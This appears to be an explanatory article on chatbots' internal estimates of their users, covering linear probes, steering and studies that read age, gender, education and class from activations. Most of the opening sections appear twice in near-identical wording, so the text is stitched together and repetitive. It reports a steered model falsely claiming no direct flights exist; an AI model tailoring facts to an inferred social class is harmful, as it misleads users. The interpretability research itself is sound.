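# Internal user models in conversational AI and the probes that read them

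## What it means for a chatbot to hold an estimate of its user

A user model is the information about its user that a chatbot's neural network holds while processing a conversation, such as the user's likely age, gender, level of education and social class. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as everything a language model infers about its user during their conversation. Programmers don't write these inferences in, and they may be wrong. The user normally never sees them, because they exist only as numbers inside the network. Researchers study them by reading those numbers and by changing them to see whether the chatbot's answers change. Most of this work uses open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download and examine. Outsiders can't examine the internals of the largest commercial systems.

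In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (2024), Harvard computer scientists Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg showed a lecture audience two answers from a chatbot to the same question. A user living in Boston asked for the best way to get to Hawaii for a vacation. When the chatbot's internal estimate of the user's socioeconomic status (SES) was "middle", it recommended flying and mentioned airlines with direct or connecting flights. The researchers then changed the estimate to "low" without changing the question. This time the chatbot answered, "Unfortunately, there are no direct flights from Boston to Hawaii", and suggested changing planes in Los Angeles, San Francisco or Seattle.

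That was false at the time. Hawaiian Airlines opened a nonstop route between Honolulu and Boston in April 2019, as FlightGlobal reported, and ended it only in November 2025, according to CBS News' *No more Boston to Hawaii nonstop flights?*. The model was Meta's Llama 2, according to Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers another talk by Viégas and describes the comparison as one between higher and lower status. One pair of answers is little more than an illustration, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can give different answers at the same setting.

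### The 2023 conjecture

The research began with an exchange that Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box*. In 2023 Viégas, a native speaker of Portuguese, asked ChatGPT in that language what to wear to a fancy work event. The chatbot recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. Portuguese grammar revealed the chatbot's guess about her gender, which could have gone unnoticed in English.

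In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) conjectured that neural networks contain interpretable models of the things they deal with, and that the two most important in a chatbot are a model of the user and a model of the system itself (whether it is currently producing fiction or fact, for example). The user model they proposed covers more than demographics. They cited a widely reported conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced the sentence "You have not been a good user", and guessed that some judgment of the user lay behind it.

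The essay describes its argument as tentative and untested, and it does not identify a user model in any large system. It also acknowledges an obvious objection to its example, which is that a giant Markov chain, a program that picks each next word from statistics about which words tend to follow which, would probably make the same switch from masculine to feminine. The word "dress" could directly make feminine endings more likely, without any stored gender. The answers alone can't distinguish these two explanations, so one has to look at what happens inside the network between question and answer.

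### Activations, probes and steering

A chat model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers that do arithmetic on it. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots, every token has a running list called the residual stream, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that several of these studies use. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the stream at the last token of a message can carry a good deal of information about everything before it. After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last token into a probability for every possible next token, the software picks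 one, and the process repeats.

If the network holds a guess about the user's social class, the guess has to be somewhere in those numbers. The simplest instrument for finding it is a linear probe. Researchers take a set of conversations with known labels, run the model on them, and record the activations h at one layer and one token. They then fit a list of weights θ, as long as h, so that

p = sigmoid(h·θ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

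comes out near 1 for conversations with the label and near 0 for the rest. The product h·θ is a weighted sum: multiply each activation by its weight and add up. The sigmoid squeezes that score into a probability. (Probes usually add a constant to the score as well, which makes no difference to the idea.) Fitting the probe leaves the chat model itself untouched. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

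Steering uses a direction to write instead of read. While the model is producing its answer, researchers replace h with

h' = h + N·v,

where v is a vector of length one and N sets the strength and the sign of the push. A natural choice for v is the probe's own direction, θ divided by its length. Another is the difference between the average activations of two groups of users. Ablation is the related operation of deleting whatever part of h lies along v, which gives h' = h − (h·v)v. Steering pushes the estimate towards a chosen value, whereas ablation tries to blank it out.

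As a two-dimensional example, suppose a probe for "upper-class user" has weights θ = (2, −1), and a conversation produces h = (1.0, 0.5). The score is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The length of θ is √5, about 2.24, so the unit vector v is roughly (0.89, −0.45). Steering with N = −2 subtracts 2v from h.

| | Activations | Score h·θ | Probability of "upper class" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
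| Steered, N = −2 | (−0.79, 1.39) | −2.97 | 0.05 |
| Ablated | (0.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0.50 |

The drop from 0.82 to 0.05 is guaranteed, because moving h backwards along θ lowers the score for any θ, even one fitted to noise. A steering experiment is informative because it shows how the later layers process the altered h, and whether the output text changes as a result.

### Who the user is, and three other things

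"The user's social class" can refer to four different quantities in this literature, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them. There is the user's actual class, which a researcher might learn from a survey. There is the elicited belief: the probabilities the model gives for lower, middle and upper class when someone asks it outright. There is the revealed belief, meaning the class that the model's answers to other questions presuppose, as when a request for hotel tips brings back a list of hostels. And there is the probe's output, a number that a separate classifier computes from the activations. ("Belief" is shorthand here for probabilities and regularities in output, and implies nothing about a mind.)

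Explaining a chatbot's behaviour often requires knowing what class the model thinks its user belongs to, rather than the user's actual class. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth to check it against, since what matters is who the model takes the user to be. In their illustration, changing the inferred income from middle to low shifts travel recommendations towards cheaper options, whatever the user's actual finances.

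How well it works to ask a model directly for its estimate of the user seems to depend on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which studies probability judgments in general, not estimates of users, compared a single stated probability with an estimate of the model's underlying belief inferred from many of its responses. The single answer recovered over 90% of the fuller estimate's predictive performance in the best models, but was a much poorer summary in weak ones. That is some reason for caution with the small models that most user-model studies rely on. Models can also refuse or hedge when asked open questions about the user, so Holmov and colleagues use multiple-choice questions.

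Revealed beliefs are inferred from what a model's answers presuppose, without asking the model directly what it believes about the user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks where to renew a driver's license. An answer that names an office in Tokyo presupposes that the user lives in Japan. But the follow-up question can bias the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Such a default comes with the question, so it is very weak evidence of what the model picked up from the conversation.

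A probe's output depends on its training labels. A probe trained on users' true genders learns whatever in the activations predicts true gender. It may correctly classify a user whom the model's answers treat as the opposite sex, and it then counts as accurate while missing what drives those answers. A probe trained on beliefs elicited from the model predicts those beliefs instead, so it can be working as intended when it gets the user's gender wrong.

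The profile that some products save between sessions is different from all four of these. ChatGPT can keep a written summary of a user's past conversations, and Schneier, in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, shares a prompt that gets it to print that summary in full. The summary is ordinary text that the user can read and dispute, whereas a user model has no such written form. The two can interact, because the model also reads the saved profile, which contains many cues about who is asking. In a study of two weeks of real conversations per participant, which MIT News reported in February 2026, a condensed profile in the model's memory increased models' agreeableness more than the conversation itself did. The study, as reported, leaves open whether the profile has this effect through an internal estimate of the user.

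### Reading the estimate and changing it

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) name the general phenomenon and give a causal diagram of it. In implicit personalization, a model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailors its answer accordingly. Their example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, so the answer is brown. A British user who writes "colour" presumably has a black and white ball in mind.

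In the diagram, the text x feeds two intermediate variables, the meaning of the question s and the inferred background b, and both feed the answer y. Implicit personalization exists if setting b to different values, with everything else held fixed, changes the distribution of answers:

P(y | do(b = b₀)) ≠ P(y | do(b = b₁)).

The "do" marks an intervention, rather than an observation of users who happen to differ. Jin and colleagues judged that locating b inside a language model and setting it by hand was beyond the interpretability research of the day. Instead, they rewrote each question in the style of a different background, kept its meaning the same, and compared the two answers. This is good evidence that the cue matters, but weaker evidence that it works through a stored background. As in the "dress" problem, the rewriting also changes the words, which might affect the answer directly.

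Steering, if it works, provides the missing intervention because it changes b without changing any word of x. Any claimed user model should therefore meet two requirements, which Choi and colleagues call consistency and control. Consistency requires that the value read from the activations match the belief revealed in the model's later answers. Control requires that altering the activations to change that value also change the answers accordingly. For example, if steering changes the reading from female to male, advice on formal outfits should change from women's clothes to men's.

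Consistency alone is not enough because a network can carry information that it never uses. The residual stream contains a lot of information about the text, and a probe will use anything in it that correlates with the label. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the name with which a user signed off and, separately, whether the message had linguistic features associated with men or with women. A probe could recover the gender of the name from the activations with up to 72% accuracy, yet the names had no effect on the model's output. The linguistic features were much easier to decode, at over 97%, and did affect the output. I would not rely too heavily on this contrast, because 72% accuracy is a fairly weak signal.

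## What it means for a chatbot to hold an estimate of its user

In conversational AI, a user model is the information about the user that a chatbot's neural network holds during a conversation, such as a likely age, gender, level of education or social class. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as everything a language model infers about its user during their exchange. Programmers don't write these inferences in, they may be wrong, and the user normally never sees them because they exist only as numbers inside the network. Researchers study them by reading those numbers, and by changing them to see whether the chatbot's answers change. Most of this work uses open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download and examine. Outsiders cannot do the same with the largest commercial systems.

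Harvard computer scientists Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg showed a lecture audience two chatbot answers to the same question in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (2024). The user asked for the best way to get from their home in Boston to Hawaii for a vacation. With its internal estimate of the user's socioeconomic status at "middle", the chatbot recommended flying and mentioned airlines with direct or connecting flights. When the researchers changed the estimate to "low" and kept the question the same, the chatbot answered, "Unfortunately, there are no direct flights from Boston to Hawaii", and suggested changing planes in Los Angeles, San Francisco or Seattle.

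That was false at the time. Hawaiian Airlines opened a nonstop route between Honolulu and Boston in April 2019, as FlightGlobal reported, and ended it only in November 2025, according to CBS News' *No more Boston to Hawaii nonstop flights?*. The model was Meta's Llama 2, according to Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers another talk by Viégas and describes the comparison as one between higher and lower status. One pair of answers is little more than an illustration, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and the same setting can produce different answers on different tries.

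### The 2023 conjecture

The research started in 2023, when Viégas, a native speaker of Portuguese, asked ChatGPT in that language what to wear to a fancy work event (Weaver, 2025, *Inside the Black Box*). The reply recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, the chatbot switched to feminine forms. Because Portuguese grammar marks gender, the replies revealed a guess that could have gone unnoticed in English.

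In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) conjectured that neural networks contain interpretable models of the things they deal with. They proposed that the two most important in a chatbot are a model of the user and a model of the system itself (whether it is currently producing fiction or fact, for example). Their user model covers more than demographics. They pointed to a widely reported conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote "You have not been a good user", and guessed that some judgment of the user lay behind it.

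They called the argument tentative and untested, and they had not yet found a user model in any large system. They also raised an obvious objection to their own example. A giant Markov chain, a program that picks each next word from statistics about which words tend to follow which, would probably make the same switch from masculine to feminine. The word "dress" could directly make feminine endings more likely, without any stored gender. Researchers can't distinguish these two explanations by the answers alone, so they have to look at what happens inside the network between question and answer.

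### Activations, probes and steering

A chat model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots, each token's running list is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that several of these studies use, the list is 4,096 numbers long. Layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the stream at the last token of a message can carry a lot of information about the text before it. After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last token into a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

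If the network holds a guess about the user's social class, the guess has to be somewhere in those numbers. The simplest instrument for finding it is a linear probe. Researchers take a set of conversations with known labels, run the model on them, and record the activations h at one layer and one token. They then fit a list of weights θ, as long as h, so that

p = sigmoid(h·θ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

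comes out near 1 for conversations with the label and near 0 for the rest. The product h·θ is a weighted sum: multiply each activation by its weight and add up. The sigmoid squeezes that score into a probability. (Probes usually add a constant to the score as well, which makes no difference to the idea.) Fitting the probe does not alter the chat model itself. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

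Steering uses a direction to write instead of read. While the model is producing its answer, researchers replace h with

h' = h + N·v,

where v is a vector of length one and N sets the strength and the sign of the push. A natural choice for v is the probe's own direction, θ divided by its length. Another is the difference between the average activations of two groups of users. Ablation is the related operation of deleting whatever part of h lies along v, which gives h' = h − (h·v)v. Steering pushes the estimate toward a chosen value, whereas ablation tries to blank it out.

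Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that a probe for "upper-class user" has weights θ = (2, −1) and a conversation produces h = (1.0, 0.5). The score is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The length of θ is √5, about 2.24, so the unit vector v is roughly (0.89, −0.45). Steering with N = −2 subtracts 2v from h.

| | Activations | Score h·θ | Probability of "upper class" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
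| Steered, N = −2 | (−0.79, 1.39) | −2.97 | 0.05 |
| Ablated | (0.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0.50 |

Moving h backward along θ always lowers the probe's score, even if θ was fitted to pure noise, so the drop is uninformative. The useful evidence from a steering experiment is how the later layers respond to the altered h, and therefore whether the output text changes.

### Who the user is, and three other things

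"The user's social class" can refer to four different quantities in this literature, and it is easy to slide between them. There is the user's actual class, which a researcher might learn from a survey. There is the elicited belief: the probabilities the model gives for lower, middle and upper class when someone asks it outright. There is the revealed belief, meaning the class that the model's answers to other questions presuppose, as when a request for hotel tips brings back a list of hostels. And there is the probe's output, a number that a separate classifier computes from the activations. ("Belief" is shorthand here for probabilities and regularities in output, and implies nothing about a mind.)

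A chatbot's behavior is often better explained by what the model believes about its user's class than by the user's actual class. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this belief has no external ground truth to check it against, since what matters is who the model takes the user to be. In the paper's illustration, changing the inferred income from middle to low shifts travel recommendations toward cheaper options, regardless of the traveler's actual finances.

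Asking a model directly for its estimate of the user seems to work better with some models than with others. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which is about probability judgments in general and not about users, compared a single stated probability with an estimate of the model's underlying belief inferred from many of its responses. In the best models, the single answer recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the fuller estimate, but in weak models it was a much poorer summary. That is some reason for caution with the small models that most user-model studies rely on. Models can also refuse or hedge when asked open questions about the user, so Holmov and colleagues use multiple-choice questions.

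Revealed beliefs are assumptions about the user that can be inferred from a model's answers, without asking the model directly what it believes. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks where to renew a driver's license, where an answer that names an office in Tokyo presupposes that the user lives in Japan. But the follow-up question can bias the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Because this default comes with the question, it reveals very little about what the model inferred from the conversation.

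A probe's output depends on the labels used to train it. A probe trained on users' true genders learns whatever in the activations predicts true gender. It may correctly classify a woman whom the model answers as if she were a man, and it then counts as accurate even though it misses what drives the answers. A probe trained on beliefs elicited from the model is meant to predict those beliefs, so its output can differ from the user's true gender without being wrong.

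A chatbot's internal estimate of its user is different from the profile that some products save between sessions. ChatGPT can keep a written summary of a user's past conversations, and Schneier, in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, shares a prompt that gets it to print that summary in full. The summary is ordinary text that the user can read and dispute, whereas the internal estimate has no written form. The two can interact because the language model also processes the saved profile, which is rich in cues about the user. In a study of two weeks of participants' everyday conversations, reported by MIT News in February 2026, a condensed profile in the model's memory did more to make models agreeable than the conversation itself. This effect of the profile text may or may not depend on an internal estimate of the user.

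### Reading the estimate and changing it

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) use the term "implicit personalization" for a model inferring a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailoring its answer to that background, and they give a causal diagram of the process. Their example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom the answer is brown, while a British user who writes "colour" presumably has a black and white ball in mind.

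In the diagram, the text x feeds two intermediate variables, the meaning of the question s and the inferred background b, and both feed the answer y. Implicit personalization exists if setting b to different values, with the meaning held fixed, changes the distribution of answers:

P(y | do(b = b₀)) ≠ P(y | do(b = b₁)).

The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to observing users who already differ. Jin and colleagues judged that locating b inside a language model and setting it by hand was beyond the interpretability research of the day, so they rewrote each question in the style of a different background, kept its meaning the same, and compared the two answers. This is good evidence that the cue matters, but weaker evidence that it works through a stored background, because the rewriting also changes the words, which might affect the answer directly, as in the "dress" problem.

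Steering, if it works, supplies the missing intervention because it changes b without changing any word of x. A claimed user model must therefore meet two requirements, which Choi and colleagues call consistency and control. Consistency means that the value read from the activations matches the belief revealed in the model's later answers. Control means that altering the activations to change the reading also changes the answers to match. For example, if the reading changes from female to male, advice on formal outfits should change from women's clothes to men's.

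Consistency alone is not enough, because a network can carry information that it never uses. The residual stream holds a lot of information about the text, and a probe will use any of it that correlates with the label. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that simple counts of words and letter sequences predict users' attributes about as well as the best-known probes do. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the name with which a user signed off and, separately, whether the message had linguistic features associated with men or with women. A probe could recover the gender of the name from the activations with up to 72% accuracy, yet the names had no effect on the model's output. The linguistic features could be decoded with over 97% accuracy, and they did affect the output. The contrast is not perfectly clean, because 72% accuracy indicates a fairly weak signal.

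A test of control needs a random baseline, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a network. Steering along the candidate direction has to outperform a random push of the same size. In the model Qwen3-8B, Holmov and colleagues found that random vectors flipped 27% of the multiple-choice answers about the user. Choi and colleagues concede that even a representation that meets both requirements need not be the one "true" user model. They settle for predicting how the model behaves, including after interventions.

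By 2025 the conjecture had some support. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a workshop paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues from the same Harvard group, reports directions in the residual stream of several open-weight chatbots that correspond to inferences about the user. Viégas and Wattenberg speculated in 2023 that ChatGPT has a model of gender in every language, and in *Dashboards for AI* (2025) they write, more firmly, that it appears to have one. They still argue from ChatGPT's behavior, because outsiders cannot read its activations. In a 2023 footnote, they had left checking the activations to readers at OpenAI.

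## How linear probes read age, gender, education and social class

The first detailed evidence for the conjecture came from the Harvard group that had proposed it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and their co-workers trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, the chat version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Several later studies reuse the team's conversations or its way of prompting the model.

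### Conversations with invented users

A probe needs labeled examples, and researchers have few conversations for which they know the real user's age and social class. The team therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself role-play users with a given attribute, such as being an adolescent, in conversation with a chatbot. This produced 13,900 conversations, averaging about 7.5 turns each. The released data contain 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute, according to *How High Is 0.6?*.

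Age has four classes (child, adolescent, adult, older adult), gender has two (female, male), education has three (some education, high school, college or beyond) and socioeconomic status has three (lower, middle, upper). Each conversation's label is the role the researchers assigned to the simulated user. To check that the roles came through in the text, they had GPT-4 classify the simulated users, and its classifications matched the labels 88% to 95% of the time. They report no such check for education.

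The gender data originally included a non-binary class. The team dropped it after finding numerous problems in the generated text and in the classifiers trained on it, including a conflation of non-binary identity with sexual orientation. An "upper-class" conversation in this dataset is whatever GPT-3.5 or LLaMa2Chat writes when asked for an upper-class user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that the attributes come across mostly through the generating model's stereotypes, so nobody can isolate the effect of stereotypes with these data. In the LLaMa2Chat portion, the same model also wrote the users and then supplied the activations in which the probes look for them.

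### Training the reading probes

To train a reading probe for age, the researchers append the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to a conversation. They run LLaMa2Chat over the whole text and record the residual stream at the last token, which is a vector h of 5,120 numbers at each layer. At that token the network is predicting the next word, and a sensible next word would describe an age, so information about age from the earlier tokens is likely to collect there.

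The team then trains a separate classifier to distinguish each class from all the others, such as children from everyone else. Each classifier has its own weights θ and constant b. The four attributes have 12 classes in total and the model has 40 layers, so the reading probes consist of roughly 480 small classifiers.

The researchers train on 80% of the conversations and measure accuracy on the other 20%. Each classifier has 5,120 weights and at most 3,600 conversations to fit, so it could almost certainly sort its training conversations perfectly even if the labels were shuffled at random. Only the accuracy on held-out conversations is informative, and even those come from the same two generators as the training data.

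### One conversation, from text to percentage

Suppose a user writes: "Now that I'm retired I finally have time for my balcony. My granddaughter says tomatoes are easy. Which kind should I start with?" The chatbot recommends cherry tomatoes. Behind the scenes, the software adds the sentence about the user's age to a copy of the conversation, runs the model on it, and takes the 5,120 numbers at the last token of one of the layers where the probes work well. Each of the four age classifiers then computes its score. With invented but plausible numbers, the result might look like this:

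| Classifier | Score h·θ + b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Child | −4.2 | 0.01 |
| Adolescent | −3.9 | 0.02 |
| Adult | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Older adult | 2.1 | 0.89 |

The class with the highest output becomes the prediction, which a screen could show as "older adult, 89%". The team built such a screen, a dashboard called TalkTuner. The project page *Demo of our TalkTuner system* explains that the dashboard starts at "unknown" and that the probes compute new confidence scores after each turn. The 89% is one classifier's output, and it would equal the real chance that this user is an older adult only if real users wrote like the simulated ones and the classes were about as common in both groups.

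The four outputs add up to about 1.3 because each classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction, independent of the others. For the same reason, all the predictions can be no. If the software repeats the procedure for SES, the tomato question provides little evidence, and the scores might be −1.4 for lower, −0.4 for middle and −2.2 for upper. The outputs are then 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10, so no class passes one half and the sensible reading is "none of these". A single classifier that had to divide 100% among the three classes would turn the same scores into 65% for middle class.

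But this advantage mostly disappears for gender. With only two classes, "female against the rest" and "male against the rest" are the same task with the labels swapped. The best weights for one are the best weights for the other with the signs reversed, so the two outputs of a fully trained pair add up to 1. They can't both be low, which would mean "neither", but they can both be near 0.5. The gender training data also didn't include users of no particular gender, from which a probe could learn what a lack of evidence looks like. *What gives you away*, a LessWrong post from August 2026 that replicates these probes on another model, reports that a neutral message produced a reading of 0.94 for male.

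### Control probes and the accuracy figures

The sentence appended for the reading probes prompts the model for the attribute. A model might therefore estimate the user's age only at that point, without having that estimate while it answers a question about tomatoes. To avoid this problem, the researchers train the control probes in the same way on the same conversations, but take the activations at the end of the user's own message.

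The team's motive was practical. The probes that read the attribute most accurately did not give the most effective handle for changing the model's answers, so the team trained this second set for steering. But the control probes are also the better evidence about ordinary conversation, because they read the network at the point where it is about to reply. The best accuracies on held-out conversations were:

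| Attribute | Classes | Random guess | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 3 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| SES | 3 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Removing the sentence lowers accuracy by only two or three percentage points. So the activations already contain the information that separates these simulated users before the model is prompted for it, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it.

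I would not read much into the order of the attributes. The held-out portion has roughly 600 to 900 conversations per attribute, which gives a sampling error of up to about two points either way, and picking the best of 40 layers on those same conversations slightly inflates the scores. The probes do seem to outperform GPT-4 on at least one attribute, since GPT-4's agreement with the labels was as low as 88% and no reading probe scored below 94%. This is probably because the probes learned from thousands of examples how these two generators portray each kind of user, while GPT-4 had to rely on its own idea of how such people write.

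### What the rise with depth can show

Probe accuracy was lower in the early layers and generally rose with depth. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* takes this as a sign that the probes do more than pick up information from the raw text. The reasoning is that early layers stay close to the words, so a probe that needed only the words should already do well there. Higher accuracy in later layers therefore suggests that the network has computed something about the user in between.

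The rise in probe accuracy with depth is weaker evidence of a user model than it seems. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token of the appended sentence represents only the word "is". It is identical for every conversation in the dataset, so no probe could beat chance on it. The layers then bring in information from earlier tokens, and accuracy would rise with depth whether that information formed a crude tally of words like "retired" and "granddaughter" or a considered estimate of age. The more basic objection from *How High Is 0.6?*, that wording alone does about as well, also still stands.

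In their 2024 lecture, Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether the probe reads a "world model or a word model". When a user writes that they own a Rolls-Royce, the SES probe predicts a wealthy user, but it might be reacting only to the brand name. So they compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the comparison with other brands, from Kia upward in price. A probe that reacts only to brand names should give the same reading for both sentences. They presented the outcome as support for a model of the user. I find this more persuasive than the rise with depth because it holds the brand name fixed, although it covers only one attribute and one kind of cue.

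### The 2025 extension to several models

All of this concerned one model from 2023. Chen and colleagues presented an extension to several open-weight chatbots at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with the same four attributes and again with role-played users. They organized it as a causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through something in between. Here the user's attribute is the cause, the chatbot's answer is the effect, and the internal representation is the proposed mediator. The analysis uses probes to measure how attributes in the input change the representation, and steering to measure how changes to the representation alter the answer.

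The activations for different groups of users were linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations could distinguish the groups. The researchers also deleted single words from the user's message and recorded how much the probe's output changed, to measure how much each word contributed to the reading. In the tomato example, "retired" would probably matter a great deal and "balcony" hardly at all.

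The most useful new result is that Chen and colleagues' probes, trained only on simulated users, predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy without further training. Quirks of GPT-3.5's role-play alone can't easily explain this. A simpler possibility remains, that men and women on Reddit use different vocabulary and the models that generated the training data imitate those differences. The accuracy would also be less impressive if one gender wrote most of the comments, and the poster does not give the split.

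### Newer models and less convenient text

The LessWrong post *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* repeats the basic finding on Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller and newer model, using age probes trained on 600 of the Harvard conversations with the same appended sentence. Accuracy climbs toward the middle of the model's 28 layers and then stays high, with some probes reaching 95%. Yet when asked outright for the user's age group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the conversation. One commenter worried that the appended sentence and the topic might be leaking the answer to the probe. The sentence is the same for every conversation, so it can't reveal the age group, but the topic can if, for example, simulated children often mention dinosaurs.

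Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández avoided that problem by writing the users' introductions from templates. Some stated an attribute, such as being 16 years old, and others gave no personal information. They added the Harvard sentence and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with an extra "no information" class so that the probes could learn to recognize a lack of evidence. Accuracy reached 100% within the first half of the layers in all three models, but the task was easy because the introduction contained the answer.

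A harder test of a probe is to train it on one kind of cue and apply it to another. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) does this with four models of 1 to 24 billion parameters, including Magistral 24B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. Probes trained on explicit demographic statements also responded to names, in line with census data on gender and race, and to occupations, in line with workforce statistics. A probe that had only memorized its training phrases could not do this, so the models must represent "I am a woman" and a typically female name in partly the same direction.

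Such transfer is weaker in ordinary conversation. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue, then tested them on natural conversations, using the model's own elicited beliefs as the labels. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, macro F1 fell from 0.98 or 0.99 to between 0.39 and 0.43. (Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over the classes, so a probe can't score well by always guessing the most common one.) Probes trained on the natural conversations themselves scored 0.70 to 0.72. So the models carry readable information in those conversations, but much of it lies along directions that probes trained on explicit statements miss.

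Real users' attributes are even harder to read. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues used more than 34,000 English conversations between chatbots and paid participants who reported their own demographics. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and did not split any participant's conversations between training and test data, so that a probe could not score well by identifying individual participants. The probes generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, but the best macro F1 was only about 0.4 with all classes included, and about 0.7 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing gives 0.5.

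Those scores are far below the 0.91 to 0.98 for simulated users, but they don't show that the models hold no estimate. One conversation may contain too little information about the person. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to name the participants' attributes from the text, it did better than always guessing the most common class on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. These probes are trained on users' true attributes, so a low score may also mean that the model's estimates are definite but wrong.

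## How the estimate forms in the first message and holds over later turns

The Harvard team's probes scored well on whole conversations, which averaged about 7.5 turns. But an estimate of the user can shape the chatbot's first answer only if it forms from the first message alone. To affect later answers, it also has to persist as the user moves on to other subjects.

### Changing one feature of a message at a time

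*What gives you away*, the August 2026 LessWrong post that repeats the Harvard probes on Llama-3.2-3B, measures how single features of a first message change the probes' readings. Its author took 48 neutral messages on everyday subjects such as travel, cooking, money and tech support, and made 520 minimal pairs by changing one feature at a time. The ten kinds of edit include adding an emoji, slang, typos or a word about price, making the grammar more complex, and stating something about the user outright. The probes read age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood from both versions, and the difference between the readings is the effect of the edit.

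The post gives these differences in logits. A logit is the probe's score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, and it is the better unit here because differences in probability shrink near 0 and 1. For a neutral question, the probe gives a 0.94 probability that the user is male, which is a logit of 2.75. Adding "as a dad of three" raises the logit to 5.5, a probability of 0.996. Adding "as a mum of three" lowers it to 0, a probability of about 0.5. Both phrases shift the logit by 2.75, but the first changes the probability by 6 points and the second by 44. The second phrase leaves the probability near 0.5 because the estimate started so far on the male side, not because the phrase had little effect.

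To compare kinds of edit, the post measures each against random edits and reports a z-score. A higher z-score means the edit's effect stands out more clearly from those of random edits.

| Attribute | Strongest cue | Other strong cues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Emoji (23.4) | Statement about the user (14.2), emotional framing (11.8), slang (8.9), spelling and punctuation (7.0) |
| Education | Complex grammar (7.2) | Statement about the user (6.8) |
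| SES | Statement about the user | Price words, slang |
| Mood | Emotional framing | Emoji, slang |

The post does not name a specific cue for age. Its author also warns that the mood probe picks up the conversation's overall emotional tone, and only partly the user's own mood.

Adding an emoji moved the gender reading by 0.62 logits on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. The z-score of 23.4 mostly reflects how little random edits do. Starting from 2.75 logits, a shift of 0.62 toward female only lowers the probability of "male" from 0.94 to 0.89. Yet adding one emoji flipped the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, which must have started closer to the boundary or moved much further than average. In one question about staying calm during turbulence, an emoji moved the reading by about 4.2 logits, from 0.88 male to 0.90 female. Every flip went from male to female, as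 one would expect when most neutral messages start on the male side. The emoji's position made little difference, since moving it from the end of the message to the middle kept 89% of the effect.

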